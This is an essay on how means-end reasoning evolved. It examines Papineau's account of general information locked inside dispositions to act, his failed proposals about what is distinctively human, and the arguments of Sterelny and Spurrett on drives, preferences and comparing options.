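# The Evolutionary Origin of Means-End Reasoning

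## What means-end reasoning is, and the simpler ways of choosing an action

Means-end reasoning is choosing an action by combining a goal with general information about which actions lead to which outcomes. People do this many times a day, but it is much less clear whether any other animal does it, or how the ability arose. The philosopher David Papineau opens *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001) with an example. He wakes up needing a haircut, and if he does not get it first thing that morning, he will not have another chance for two weeks. The barber down the road will want to discuss philosophy with him, so Papineau chooses the one in Camden Town, London. The underground will be crowded, but the weather is good and the walk takes only twenty minutes, so he had better put his shoes on, eat breakfast at once and set out.

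He had several actions open to him (two barbers, two ways of getting to Camden), and he chose among them by what each would lead to, before doing any of them. Some of the information he used was about the present scene, such as that the day was fine. The rest was general information of the form "doing B in conditions C brings about O", where B is a behaviour and O an outcome. For example, setting out on foot from his house brings him to Camden in twenty minutes. His goal was also separate from the facts he used to pursue it. If he had woken up wanting an argument about philosophy, the same fact about the local barber would have been a reason to go there instead of a reason to stay away. Such an explicit goal is a state that specifies an outcome and can combine with any relevant information, not only with one fixed response.

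What counts as means-end reasoning is partly a matter of stipulation. Papineau, in *The Evolution of Knowledge*, reserves the term for a mechanism that combines different items of general information to select behaviour. A creature with this mechanism can infer that an action will produce a result in given circumstances, even if neither it nor any ancestor has experienced the action leading to that result in those circumstances. Humans plainly can do this, since engineers knew in advance that a rocket of a certain construction would reach the moon. Papineau thinks it an open question whether any other animal can. He also suspects that a great deal of human behaviour doesn't use the mechanism, which he pictures as an appendage to an older system that controls most behaviour.

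Nearly every animal has some way of choosing suitable actions. Papineau points out in *Human Minds* that even sea cucumbers adjust their behaviour to their circumstances. Means-end reasoning needs a special explanation only if it involves more than this.

### A ladder of simpler creatures

Papineau approaches the problem by building up an imaginary creature from parts, none of which has the job of reasoning about means, and seeing how much it can do. Written as rules, this construction has five stages. In the rules, C stands for conditions the animal can detect, D for a need and B for behaviour.

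The simplest way to choose an action is to always do the same thing, following the rule *do B*. A sponge comes close, since it spends most of its life pumping water through its body and filtering out food. This works only where B is nearly always beneficial.

With senses, the rule becomes *if C, do B*, and a creature can have as many pairs of C and B as selection has installed. When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, the frog turns its head and snaps out its tongue. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls the frog's internal state at that moment a pushmi-pullyu representation, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Such a state both describes a situation (fly over there) and directs one response to it (snap over there), and no other part of the frog can use the description for anything else. Papineau (2004) observes in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*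 that this fits what biologists know of frog vision. One stream of visual information guides the catching of prey, another guides the frog around obstacles, and a third makes it jump away from looming threats. Lesions to the visual system can impair some of these abilities and spare others.

The next step is to make behaviour depend on the animal's own state as well, under the rule *if C and need D, do B*. Fish feed only when they are hungry, so the sight of food is no longer sufficient. Hunger here is a drive, an internal state whose function is to produce behaviour that secures one kind of outcome, such as food, water, sex or safety. A disposition is the standing tendency to do B in conditions C when the drive is active, and it may be innate or learned. Drives keep an animal from eating when it is full, but they also allow the same perception to lead to different behaviour. The sight of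 a tree can send an overheated animal into its shade and a hungry one up into its branches. Papineau cautions that the animal may instead be responding to the shadow when it is hot and to the fruit when it is hungry, in which case each perception still has only one response.

An animal with several drives will often have two active at once and be unable to act on both. It can choose between them by following the rule *if C and need D, do B, provided that D is the strongest need now active*. When a hawk appears over a sparrow pecking at seeds, the sparrow is both hungry and in danger, and it flies off because the need to escape is stronger. This rule requires comparing the strength of the two needs, but not the consequences of staying and flying, so the sparrow would take off even if flight were useless.

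The last of these simpler ways is learning, in which an animal follows the rule *if doing B in C has satisfied need D in the past, do B in C whenever D is again the strongest need*. A rat that has obtained food by pressing a lever presses it again when it is next hungry. Learning makes the list of rules much longer and fits it to the place where the animal lives, and it can also shape perception and basic skills such as walking. In Papineau's view it does not produce a new kind of creature, because a learned disposition guides behaviour in exactly the same way as an inherited one, even though it comes from the individual's history instead of its ancestors' history.

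A creature with all of this can track intricate features of its surroundings and carry out very complex routines, so complexity alone is poor evidence of reasoning. Such a creature also has some general information. If a fruit-eating animal tends to shake a certain kind of tree when hungry because shaking brought its ancestors fruit, then for Papineau the disposition itself embodies the information that shaking those trees yields fruit, much as the push of your legs on a hill embodies information about how high that effort will carry you. He thinks such creatures fall short because they can't use this information apart from the tendency to act.

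In *Towers and Trees*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) sees some merit in the complaint that ladders of creatures resemble the *scala naturae*, the old ranking of living things from low to high, when a Darwinian should expect a branching tree. He replies that evolution can still be cumulative, with some changes possible only after others. The ladder here assumes only that. An animal must be sensitive to its needs before it can rank them, but this doesn't mean that today's frogs remain at a stage the ancestors of rats passed through. Real frogs get hungry and can learn. Each animal above illustrates one rule, but most have more complex psychology than that rule describes.

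### Learning by association

The learning at the top of the ladder is associative learning, which links stimuli, responses and rewards that have occurred together. Much of the dispute about animal reasoning is over how much behaviour associative learning can produce on its own, so its main forms are described below.

In classical conditioning, which Pavlov studied, an animal links two stimuli. A dog that has repeatedly heard a bell just before food appears learns to respond to the bell as it did to the sight of food. When the dog is hungry, the bell alone will make it approach the place where the food usually arrives.

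In instrumental conditioning, an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in the conditions in which it brought a reward. In stimulus-response conditioning, a rat that has earned food by pressing a lever after a bell will press whenever it hears the bell, whether or not it is hungry. In response-outcome conditioning, the rat also learns that pressing brings food, and it presses only when it wants food. Such a rat could learn to press the lever at the bell when hungry and to pull a chain at the same bell when thirsty. The top rung of the ladder requires response-outcome conditioning because its rule includes a need.

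Secondary reinforcement extends the range of things an animal will work for. A neutral circumstance becomes rewarding in itself if it regularly comes before something already rewarding. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food will come to value passing the landmark, and this new reward can reinforce other behaviour even when no food follows. If the process repeats, reward can spread backwards along a route one step at a time, until the animal is working for things far from any food and its behaviour may look very much like planning to an observer.

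These mechanisms can also combine, and Papineau found that this undermined his first proposal in *Human Minds* about what sets people apart. He had proposed that other animals cannot piece together separate items of causal information to arrive at novel behaviour, meaning behaviour done for an outcome that neither they nor their ancestors have experienced it as producing. The dog with the bell is a counterexample. Its disposition to approach food carries the information that approaching food leads to eating, and its new association carries the information that food follows bells. Together they lead the dog to approach when the bell sounds, even though neither it nor any ancestor need ever have benefited from doing so. Since nearly all animals are capable of classical conditioning, nearly all can produce behaviour that is novel in this sense.

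I would not conclude from this that dogs plan.

Only the cue is new in the dog's case, because approaching food has led to eating many times before. A more demanding test would require an action that has never produced the relevant outcome, under any conditions, for the animal or its ancestors.

### What an evolutionary account has to supply

An explanation of why means-end reasoning evolved has to show more than that it is useful. It has to show what reasoning adds for a creature that already has drives, a way of settling conflicts between them, and all the forms of learning just described. That creature copes well with anything that recurs. If a response would have helped often enough over many generations, selection could have made it an innate disposition, and if it is rewarded repeatedly within a lifetime, conditioning can make it a learned one. The benefit of reasoning must therefore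 come from occasions that neither process covered, and those occasions must have been common and important enough to affect how many offspring an animal left.

Means-end reasoning also has drawbacks. It requires brain tissue, and a chain of inferences can go wrong at any step. Working out consequences also takes time, so a frog that deliberated would catch fewer flies. Papineau makes the related point in *The Evolution of Knowledge* that a highly reliable method of forming beliefs is worth little if the information arrives too late to act on.

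An account of how means-end reasoning evolved also needs a path of small steps, each useful when it appeared. Papineau speaks of "hammer and nail" hurdles in the evolution of complex cognitive abilities, which suggests two parts that are of little use without each other. He complains that Evolutionary Psychologists, who regard the mind as a collection of innate special-purpose modules, have mostly assumed that natural selection can deliver adaptive traits when an animal needs them. Means-end reasoning seems to face this kind of hurdle. Conclusions about what leads to what don't help an animal unless they can influence its movements, and a mechanism that lets them do so is useless until the animal can draw such conclusions.

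Finally, means-end reasoning could be an adaptation or a by-product. An adaptation is a trait that selection favoured for what it does. A by-product came along with other traits that selection favoured; Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin popularised the word "spandrel" for it. Papineau gives arithmetic and music as likely by-products, since other abilities are enough to explain them once they enter a culture, and there has probably been too little time for selection of genes that favour them. Means-end reasoning could likewise be a side effect of, for example, language. At the other extreme, it could be a complex faculty in the brain that evolved only for means-end reasoning.

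Papineau rejects both extremes, and he argues well against the pure by-product view. Before means-end reasoning existed, only genes and conditioning set an animal's dispositions. Reasoning has to be able to set new ones ("next time I see a post box I'll insert this letter"), and it is hard to see how culture alone could have given thought that control over behaviour. So selection must have favoured at least this ability. But the argument shows only that a small part of means-end reasoning is an adaptation. Papineau allows that a minor genetic change might have connected behaviour to processing that had evolved for language or for understanding other minds, in which case most of the machinery behind means-end reasoning would not have evolved for it. A by-product can also acquire a function later, so a trait's origin and its persistence can have different explanations. Papineau thinks that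 the human talent for forming true beliefs began as a side effect of other abilities, and that selection may then have encouraged it because it was useful.

The main accounts of means-end reasoning disagree about what the most advanced of the simpler creatures, one run by well-trained dispositions, was missing. Papineau (2001), in *The Evolution of means-End Cognition; Why Animals Cannot Think*, argues that the gap was in information, because animals perform only those means that they or their ancestors have already used to reach an end, whereas humans can learn by observation that a new means will work. He is less confident in *Human Minds*, where every version of the proposal he tries conflicts with some well-attested animal behaviour. The philosopher Kim Sterelny puts more weight on motivation, and on the step from drives to preferences about the state of the outside world. On another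 view, reasoning was useful because it let animals make their mistakes in thought before they made them in action. A further view holds that it appeared late, with imitation and language. These positions differ over which failing of the simpler creature, if any, was serious enough for natural selection to act on, and whether that failing was widespread among animals or confined to our recent ancestors.

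## Papineau: general information locked inside dispositions to act

Papineau came to means-end reasoning because he saw a gap in Evolutionary Psychology. Its advocates compare the mind's modules, which might recognise faces, choose mates or spot cheats, to the tools of a Swiss Army knife. In *Human Minds* Papineau notes that they also talk freely about people, and even animals, "deciding" what to do from the output of these modules, without saying what does the deciding. *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* gives the example of how he chose his barber. One module might have supplied the facts about the talkative man and another the facts about the route to Camden, but neither could have weighed the walk against the conversation.

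Papineau proposes one extra module that combines information from the other modules when selecting an action. He does not rely on the central system proposed by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a part of the brain outside the modules that mediates intelligently between the senses and behaviour. Evolutionary Psychologists distrust that idea, and Papineau allows that they may be right. He also sees no need for a supervisor that decides which module to switch on, since he thinks a brain could be organised to settle this without one.

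In *The Evolution of Knowledge*, Papineau describes a simple mind without means-end reasoning to show what it would lack. Its input modules detect particular circumstances, such as which objects are nearby or whose face is in view, and some pass this information to other modules or to memory. Its output modules produce behaviour, from reaching and walking to making a sandwich or greeting a friend. Links between the two determine which inputs trigger which behaviour, given the creature's current needs. This mind has no component for discovering that one thing leads to another.

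Such a mind nevertheless contains a great deal of general information. When the visual system concludes from fragments of retinal data that there is an edge ahead, it relies on the fact that such data have nearly always come from edges. Papineau must explain why a creature can have so much general information and still be unable to reason with it.

### How a disposition can carry information

His explanation starts from teleosemantics, the theory that what a state represents depends on its biological function, which is the effect that led natural selection to favour earlier versions of it. In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau applies the theory first to beliefs and desires. A desire for ice cream has the function of getting the person to eat ice cream, so that is the outcome it represents. A belief steers behaviour in the service of whatever desires are active and has no effect of its own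 to produce. Its content is the condition under which that behaviour would satisfy those desires. If you want ice cream and go to the fridge, you believe that there is ice cream in the fridge, even if the belief was caused only by a memory of what the fridge used to contain.

In *Human Minds* Papineau extends this to creatures with only drives, perceptions and dispositions. Suppose a hungry fish does B in conditions C because its ancestors got food that way. The function of its hunger is to produce behaviour that gets food, so the hunger represents food. The disposition can serve its function only if doing B in C brings food. Papineau therefore takes the disposition to represent a general fact, that doing B in C leads to food. When the hungry fish perceives C, its hunger supplies the goal, its perception the present circumstances and its disposition the general fact. Together they produce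 B, as if the fish had drawn a small practical inference.

Papineau is reluctant to give much weight to the possible objection that the fish merely knows how to feed and has no stored statement about feeding. An animal with the disposition must differ physically from an animal without it, and this physical difference plays the same role in producing B as a stored sentence would. That seems right for this one inference, but unlike a stored sentence, the fish's disposition can't serve as a premise in other inferences.

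### The apple tree

Papineau's main example is a primate with two dispositions. When it is hungry, it shakes apple trees to bring down the fruit. When a predator threatens it, it throws any apples within reach. One day a predator appears while the primate is near an apple tree, but there are no apples on the ground.

The primate has the information that shaking the tree produces apples and that throwing apples repels predators. It follows that shaking the tree would help when a predator appears and the primate has no apples. But the primate doesn't shake it, because only hunger triggers shaking in this animal. The predator triggers throwing instead.

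Natural selection could fill the gap. If some of the primate's ancestors had happened to shake trees when predators appeared, they would have had apples to throw and would have survived more often, and the tendency would have spread. But this would be a third disposition with its own history of success, and the animal would not have derived it from the other two. Learning within a lifetime has the same limitation. A primate conditioned to shake trees for food and to throw apples at predators still won't shake a tree when it sees a predator, because its training linked predators only to throwing. In both cases, some animal must happen to perform the useful combination without understanding it, and benefit from it, before a disposition to repeat it can develop.

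A primate with explicit general information could shake the tree the first time. Explicit general information is stored so that it can guide many actions and enter new inferences, rather than only as a tendency to perform one action. The primate could combine "shaking produces apples" with anything else it knew about apples, including facts learned in situations unrelated to food.

Papineau qualifies the example in a footnote. Apples regularly come before eating, so secondary reinforcement could give the primate a desire to have apples to hand. Its experience with trees would then dispose it to shake them whenever it wanted apples, for whatever reason. If the sight of a predator also made it want apples, it would shake the tree after all. Papineau also describes an innate version. Selection might have given a primate a desire for apples when predators threaten, purely because of past encounters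 with predators, and a tendency to shake trees when it wants apples, purely because of past hunger. It would then shake the tree under threat even though none of its ancestors had done so.

So an animal without explicit general information can sometimes use the information it has for a new purpose. But it still needs a desire that selection or experience has already attached to the right occasion, and the information guides only one action, shaking.

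### Three proposals that failed

In *Human Minds* Papineau tests three versions of an ability that only humans might have. The last is his 2001 thesis that only humans learn new means by observation. He gives up each version when he finds an animal that has the ability.

The dog that approaches at the sound of a bell is a counterexample to the first version, which concerned novel action. Papineau treats what happens in the dog as an inference from two premises, that approaching food leads to eating and that food follows bells. The dog's new disposition carries the conclusion that approaching when the bell sounds leads to eating.

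Hearing the bell activates the state that normally registers food, and this state triggers whatever behaviour food would trigger. Nothing in the dog has to examine the two premises and notice that they fit together. Papineau still counts the process as an inference, because states that represent the premises produce a state that represents the conclusion.

The dog succeeds where the primate in the original example failed because the dog stores its information differently. Its association leads from one perception to another, and the second perception already triggers the right behaviour. The primate had two tendencies to act, and neither could trigger the other. So whether an animal can combine two pieces of information depends on how it stores them as well as on their content.

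Papineau then sets a higher standard, since the dog had only transferred an old means to a new circumstance. He calls an action strongly novel if neither the animal nor its ancestors ever got the outcome from that action in any circumstances. Secondary reinforcement can produce even strongly novel actions. An animal may come to want something because it satisfies one need, and later find that it also satisfies another. The new need then makes the animal want the thing, and wanting it triggers the action that produced it before. In an experiment by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, for example, rats worked to relieve thirst in a way that had previously relieved only their hunger. Papineau again allows that this is an inference, in which two dispositions combine to produce a third.

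In both cases, though, the animal had itself done the relevant things and enjoyed the results. The last version therefore concerned learning from observation. Papineau illustrates it with a story about monkeys at a research station in Puerto Rico. He heard the story third-hand, so he offers it only to make the logic clear. The monkeys' trainers sometimes put coconuts in the camp fire, where they burst open, and the monkeys ate the flesh. The monkeys seemed unable to learn that they could put coconuts in the fire themselves. Even when one monkey somehow acquired the trick, the others did not pick it up.

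Conditioning would explain this failure. A reward strengthens what an animal was doing just before it, and these monkeys had only been sitting and watching. They might also come to associate the sight of a coconut going into the fire with food. That would make them salivate and approach when somebody else put one in, but it would not make them put one in themselves. A person who saw a coconut fall from a tree into a fire and burst open could learn from this how to open coconuts.

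This version also failed, because Japanese quail copy another quail's action only if they have seen it bring a reward. Papineau had no fourth proposal. He still regards learning from observation as a crucial step in evolution, whichever animals took it, because the standard forms of conditioning involve only actions that an animal or its ancestors have performed and results they have experienced.

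The three failures weaken Papineau's claim about what is distinctively human much more than his account of how simpler creatures hold general information. Each version of that claim specified a kind of new behaviour that such creatures supposedly could not produce. The counterexamples show that dispositions and associations can combine to produce new behaviour in more ways than he had expected, but not that any of these animals can use a general fact outside its usual role for whatever purpose they like.

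### The step from dispositions to explicit information

In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, which discusses Sterelny's work, Papineau asks how animals store different kinds of information, and no longer tries to say which species are capable of means-end reasoning. When an animal sees a tree, its perceptual system changes temporarily, and the animal can use that change in acting on various motives. General information about causes is usually stored differently. A rat's information that pressing a lever yields food probably consists in its inclination to press the lever when it is hungry. If so, the rat has no way to use this information to guide any other action.

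Response-outcome conditioning doesn't remove the restriction. A rat that responds to a bell by pressing a lever when hungry and pulling a chain when thirsty uses its perception of the bell for two purposes, but it still uses its information about the lever only in pressing the lever. Rats can even distinguish real causes from coincidences, since they stop pressing if food arrives just as often when they don't press. Papineau agrees with Sterelny that experiments have shown rats using this knowledge only to press levers.

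Papineau concludes that the development that needs explaining is the shift from holding causal information in dispositions to representing it explicitly, so that it can be used in open-ended inference. He believes that most animals keep most of their general causal information in dispositions. He leaves open whether the shift happened in several kinds of animal or only in our recent ancestors.

This claim is weaker than the 2001 thesis, and I think better. Finding a clever rat or quail doesn't by itself refute it, and it gives an evolutionary account something definite to explain. It is compatible with Papineau's earlier reluctance to separate know-how from stored statements if a disposition and an explicit record can represent the same fact but differ in what the animal can infer from it. Papineau makes much the same point in *Human Minds* when he warns against assuming that representation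 is absent wherever inference is limited.

Explicit information also need not cover every subject. *The Evolution of Knowledge* gives the example of rats and other mammals, which can use representations of their surroundings to solve new spatial problems, such as finding their way through a simple maze. Papineau already counts this as means-end reasoning, because the animal combines many pieces of information about where each movement would take it. The same animal might be unable to reason about apples and predators. He suggests that spatial reasoning, or something like it, may have come first and that evolution then adapted it to other subjects. He finds it suggestive that people tend to picture intellectual problems in geometrical terms. That is thin evidence, but a system that reasons about one subject is a plausible intermediate stage, and the shift to explicit information needs such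 stages if it happened in small steps.

### Reasoning added to an older system

In *The Evolution of Knowledge*, Papineau also describes how reasoning could set new dispositions. Most activity goes on as before, with perceptions and needs triggering familiar routines. When the stakes are high and there is time, the means-end system works out the best course of action from the general information available to it. It then sets a link in the older system so that a certain cue will trigger a certain routine. The link may be temporary, as when somebody decides to post a letter, or permanent, as when somebody decides to eat fish instead of meat from now on.

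In the apple tree example, this means a primate able to reason would need no new machinery for shaking. Its conclusion would only have to make the predator trigger a routine it already had. This reduces the "hammer and nail" difficulty, in which two parts are useless without each other. Conditioning already changes the older system's links between perceptions and actions, so reasoning requires only a new way of changing them. Papineau does not explain how the brain acquired this new way.

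The older processes also continue to run alongside the new one. Papineau's example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal. People who have measured the lines still see one as longer. If they are asked without warning to point at the longer line, they will point at the one that looks longer, but if they have to bet a large sum, they will rely on the measurement.

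Papineau thinks errors in reasoning work in the same way. Suppose that 1 per cent of people like you have a certain cancer, and that a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of those without it. Out of 1,000 people, the test will be positive for all 10 who have the cancer and for 99 of the 990 who don't. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 10 in 109 chance of having the cancer, or about 9 per cent. Somebody who has done this sum may still feel that a positive result makes cancer likely. In his view, the decision to do the sum instead of guessing is a product of means-end reasoning. That decision creates a disposition to calculate when such problems come up, but people still make the quick guess as well.

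These cases support the view that fast and deliberate processes coexist, but they give weaker support to the further claim that deliberation controls behaviour by resetting dispositions. If deliberation could move the body directly and competed with the older system for control, people would still see the illusion and still feel drawn to the wrong answer. The case for resetting rests mostly on a general evolutionary argument in *Human Minds*. Each new ability had to add to what was already there and bring some immediate advantage, so Papineau expects advanced reasoning to feed into older systems of control. He estimates that any ability unique to humans evolved within about the last five million years. If means-end reasoning is one of those abilities, it must have been a fairly modest addition to the mind of an ape.

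### Whether a disposition is really a representation

A sceptic could say that Papineau sets too low a standard for representation. If a tendency to shake trees represents the fact that shaking yields fruit, then any reliable mechanism would seem to represent the facts that make it work. Cognitive scientists have had this dispute about the Watt governor, a device whose spinning arms regulate the speed of a steam engine. As Tonneau recounts, William Bechtel held that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the flywheel. Others took the failure to settle such a simple case as a sign that the field needed a stricter definition of representation.

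For Papineau, a representation must adjust behaviour to circumstances so as to bring about some result. A simple system of drives, sensory states and innate dispositions meets this requirement, because each drive aims at a specific outcome. To identify that outcome, he borrows a test from the philosopher Karen Neander. Eating leads to digestion, survival and eventually offspring, and all of these are in some sense what hunger is for. Neander picks out the effect whose absence would show that a particular part, and no other, had malfunctioned. For the lungs, that effect is getting oxygen into the blood rather than to the muscles, because a faulty heart can also stop oxygen from reaching the muscles. By the same test, the desire for sex aims at sexual activity and not at conception, which can fail for other reasons.

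Papineau accepts that when a creature has no integrated system of drives, content is relative to the system we consider. A signal in a frog's brain may mean "fly" as part of the system that catches prey, and "nutrient source" as part of the system that digests it. He doesn't count genes as representations, at least not serious ones. A gene causes a cell to make a protein, but it doesn't indicate that circumstances call for this protein and not another. He adds that if every state with a function represented that function, the notion of representation would be useless.

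This exclusion creates a difficulty for his own account of innate dispositions. Like a gene, a frog's tendency to snap at flies doesn't change during the frog's life to suit how well snapping works, although the frog's perceptions do vary with its surroundings. Papineau could reply that, unlike a gene, the tendency works together with drives and perceptions to select an action. This difference is real, but it may only show that the tendency is part of a system that contains representations. Learned dispositions are easier to defend. A rat would not have acquired its tendency to press the lever if pressing had not produced food, so the tendency reflects a fact about the rat's surroundings.

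If innate and learned dispositions both carry general information, means-end reasoning could have begun when evolution made existing information available for wider use. If only learned dispositions carry it, means-end reasoning could have begun this way only in animals that learn, and other animals would first have needed a way to acquire general information. Whatever we call a representation, a creature with only the two tendencies in the original apple-tree example will not shake the tree for ammunition.

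### What would show that information is explicit

The other objection is that Papineau does not say how to recognise explicit information in an animal. New behaviour is not a sufficient sign of it, as his three failed proposals show. Even his working definition of means-end reasoning is hard to apply, since the dog with the bell seems to meet it on the analysis in *Human Minds*. In one paper Papineau also suggests that Dickinson's rats need not be putting pieces of general information together, but in the other he is willing to say that they infer.

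Papineau proposes that a perception is not tied to any particular response if it leads to different behaviour when the animal has different motives. He prefers this test for perceptions to Sterelny's approach of counting responses. A vervet monkey that recognises an eagle may hide, get ready to fight or merely become more alert, but this variety doesn't establish that it is using one piece of information in three ways. The monkey may be distinguishing an eagle nearby from an eagle far off, with one fixed response to each. Papineau gives no corresponding test for general information, which is where he thinks the important change took place.

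The content of a state is unlikely to provide a test for explicit information. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that teleosemantics, combined with the common claim that simple representations both describe and direct, implies that all representations do both. If Artiga is right, a supporter of Papineau's theory who accepts the claim about simple representations can't identify explicit information as the kind that only describes, and will have to look at how an animal uses the information.

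Papineau and Heyes (2006), in *Rational or associative?*, come close to rejecting the demand for a test. They argue that no single line divides associative from rational processes, because evolution adds particular abilities by modifying earlier mechanisms. They think researchers should explain how animals do specific things and stop asking whether animals are rational in general. This is sensible advice for somebody studying quail, but if the shift to explicit information is the one that matters, we still need some idea of what would count as evidence that a species had made it.

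One possible test of whether an animal's information is explicit comes from the philosophy of concepts. In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley describes a creature with conceptual abilities as able to take information apart, recombine the elements freely and transfer them to other contexts. Suppose that a primate has only ever shaken apple trees for food. If its information is explicit, it should also be able to shake a tree to get something to throw, and to keep still when falling apples would wake a predator asleep under the tree. In the predator case, the fact that shaking brings down apples is a reason not to shake, whereas a tendency to shake when hungry could only make the animal more likely to shake.

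A single success of this kind would not settle whether a primate was using explicit information. The behavior could still have an associative explanation, such as a learned fear of noise near predators or a desire that nobody had thought of. But each of these explanations needs its own history of selection or reward. Explicit information would become the better explanation if a primate used the same fact correctly at the first opportunity in several unrelated situations, and researchers knew enough about its experience to rule out those histories.

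## Sterelny and others: why explicit goals replace a list of drives

Papineau's primate would have shaken the tree if it had wanted apples for whatever purpose, so part of its problem was its goals. Kim Sterelny starts from goals in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). An animal with only drives has a list of needs, each with its own signal and behaviors. Sterelny asks what such an animal would gain from preferences, which he defines as motivations that represent a state of the outside world to bring about and that the animal can rank against each other. The gain is not obvious, since an animal that drinks because it feels thirsty gets as much water as one that thinks of a drink and wants it.

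### How far drives can go

Sterelny had already argued that belief-like states evolved because simple cues are often unreliable. A cockroach runs when hairs on its body detect a puff of air, which works because enough of those puffs come from predators. Other cues are easier to exploit. Some predators imitate the flashes fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that approach. Cuckoos lay eggs in reed warblers' nests that can closely resemble the warblers' own. Before rejecting an egg, a warbler takes into account the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. Sterelny thinks that belief-like states developed where animals had to combine cues in this way and had several possible responses.

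Sterelny denies that the same argument works for motivation. The philosopher David Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, traces this to a contrast Sterelny draws between the world outside an animal and its own body. A cuckoo benefits when a warbler mistakes its egg, but no part of the warbler benefits when its brain misjudges how much water the body needs. Selection should therefore make internal signals of need accurate. When two drives favour different behaviour, a built-in ranking can determine which one the animal follows. Sterelny cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that intelligent systems could consist of layers of simple control, some of which override others. An animal organised like this never has to compare the results of its actions.

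On Sterelny's view, preferences become useful when an animal has many possible actions and many things worth wanting. They make it more efficient to choose from a large range of behaviour, reduce the number of separate motivational states, and let the animal pursue things that its ancestors never needed. Spurrett finds the exposition cryptic and complains that Sterelny says very little to support the claim about the number of states. The point about new needs is easier to defend. Selection takes many generations to install a drive, but people can want to repair a roof without having inherited a drive to do so.

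Sterelny thinks the change from drives to preferences is probably incomplete even in people. His clearest examples of action that fits a psychology of beliefs and preferences come from playing games such as bridge and chess. Readers disagree about which other animals he credits with preferences. Papineau takes him to suggest that preferences may exist only in the hominid lineage, whereas Spurrett (2013), in *Important Sources*, reads him as confident that primates have them and undecided about rats.

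### Four marks of preference

Papineau finds four marks in Sterelny's chapter that should separate preferences from drives, and he doubts that any of them does.

According to Sterelny, preferences free motivation from immediate feeling. A drink feels good at once to a thirsty person, while a wish to reread *Middlemarch* seems to involve no such sensation. Papineau responds with the case of a patient whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliott, who had lost the ability to react emotionally to real or imagined situations. Elliott would reflect on an everyday choice for up to half an hour without deciding. Papineau concludes that a desire with no link to feeling would not move anyone to act. But Elliott's case shows only that choice needs some kind of feeling. A reader can enjoy the thought of a book she won't open until the weekend, whereas her thirst depends on the present state of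 her body. Part of Sterelny's contrast therefore holds, because an animal that responds with feeling to an outcome it only imagines can pursue goals that don't arise from a current bodily need.

Sterelny also holds that preferences aim at changes in the outside world, such as a new roof, while drives register internal quantities, such as blood sugar. Papineau replies that what switches a drive on and off may differ from what the drive is for. Hormones regulate the male sex drive, but he takes its target to be impregnating the female, not lowering hormone levels. (Elsewhere he says the target is sexual activity, which isn't a hormone level either.) In other cases the two coincide. A system that regulates body temperature aims at a certain temperature, and departures from it switch the system on.

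The sex drive is a good counterexample to the claim that drives have only internal targets, but it doesn't show that the animal can use the target in choosing what to do. A drive can have an external target simply because selection favoured its effect outside the animal. A drive like this may only ever trigger one routine, in which case it falls short of an explicit goal.

Papineau agrees with Sterelny that the ability to acquire new wants was a crucial step. But many birds and mammals already have this ability through secondary reinforcement, for anything they can recognise. Wants acquired this way depend on experience. An animal must have met a landmark on the way to food before it can want to reach it, and the landmark loses its appeal once food stops following it. Secondary reinforcement doesn't obviously explain how a householder who has never had a leak can want a new roof after reading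 a surveyor's report. So the ability to learn new wants doesn't distinguish preferences from drives, although the ability to work out that something is worth wanting may.

Sterelny's most interesting evidence is behaviour that serves two motives at once. Mating chimpanzees sometimes suppress their cries, which suggests they are trying to avoid detection as well as to mate. Sparrows call others to join them at a feeding site that looks risky. Sterelny thinks drives would form a winner-take-all system, in which the strongest drive controls behaviour and the rest have no influence. Papineau sees no reason to expect this even in simple animals. An animal that can eat and watch for predators at the same time doesn't need to choose between hunger and fear. He thinks one has to prevail if the two require incompatible behaviour.

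This overlooks compromises. Suppose a hungry bird can feed in an open field, feed beside a hedge or stay hidden. On an invented scale, the field has food worth 10 and a risk of 8, the hedge has food worth 6 and a risk of 2, and the hiding place has neither food nor risk. Hunger alone would send the bird to the field and fear alone would keep it hidden, but the hedge is the best choice, with a net score of 4 against 2 for the field and 0 for hiding. Unless selection or learning has already given the bird a habit of feeding beside hedges, it has to weigh food against safety to find this out. The ability to weigh them is a real advance on just following the strongest drive.

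Papineau concludes that apes and people differ from other animals in degree. They can value more things because they can represent more things, and they use the same motivational machinery as many other species. He would look for the important change in how animals store causal information. Imagining an absent outcome and inferring that something new is worth wanting are both representational abilities, so they fit his conclusion well. Weighing food against safety fits it less well, because an animal could represent both perfectly and still be unable to compare them.

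### A common scale for comparing options

Spurrett argues that the main job of motivation is to compare options, and that Sterelny has underestimated how hard this is. Internal signals are less reliable than Sterelny's argument requires. Artificial sweeteners, for example, activate receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. The body also has no single sensor for temperature, and must combine signals from receptors spread unevenly over the skin. On the nose, receptors for cold outnumber those for warmth by about eight to one, while the lips have almost none for cold. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, adds that there is also conflict within an animal's body, since parasites live in it and even the genes of one individual can have different interests.

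Even with perfect signals of its needs, an animal must still choose how to meet them. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A dehydrated one can drink or eat, because almost all food contains some water. These options differ in how much energy and time they take and how dangerous they are.

A fixed ranking of needs is a poor guide in such cases. If any amount of safety outranks any amount of food, an animal can never accept a slight risk for a large meal. But very hungry animals often take risks that better-fed ones avoid. Spurrett allows that an animal might switch between broad modes such as foraging and fleeing, but it would still have to choose among the options within each mode and decide when switching was worthwhile.

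Spurrett argues that the animal needs a common scale for comparing its actions. It attaches a value to each action open to it, given its surroundings and present needs, and tends to choose an action with a higher value. These values have to be more abstract than any particular resource an action uses or gains. Calories would work if food were always the scarcest resource, but sometimes water or time is scarcer. Spurrett calls these values preferences, but they are not preferences in Sterelny's sense, because an animal can rank its actions without representing the outcome it is trying to bring about.

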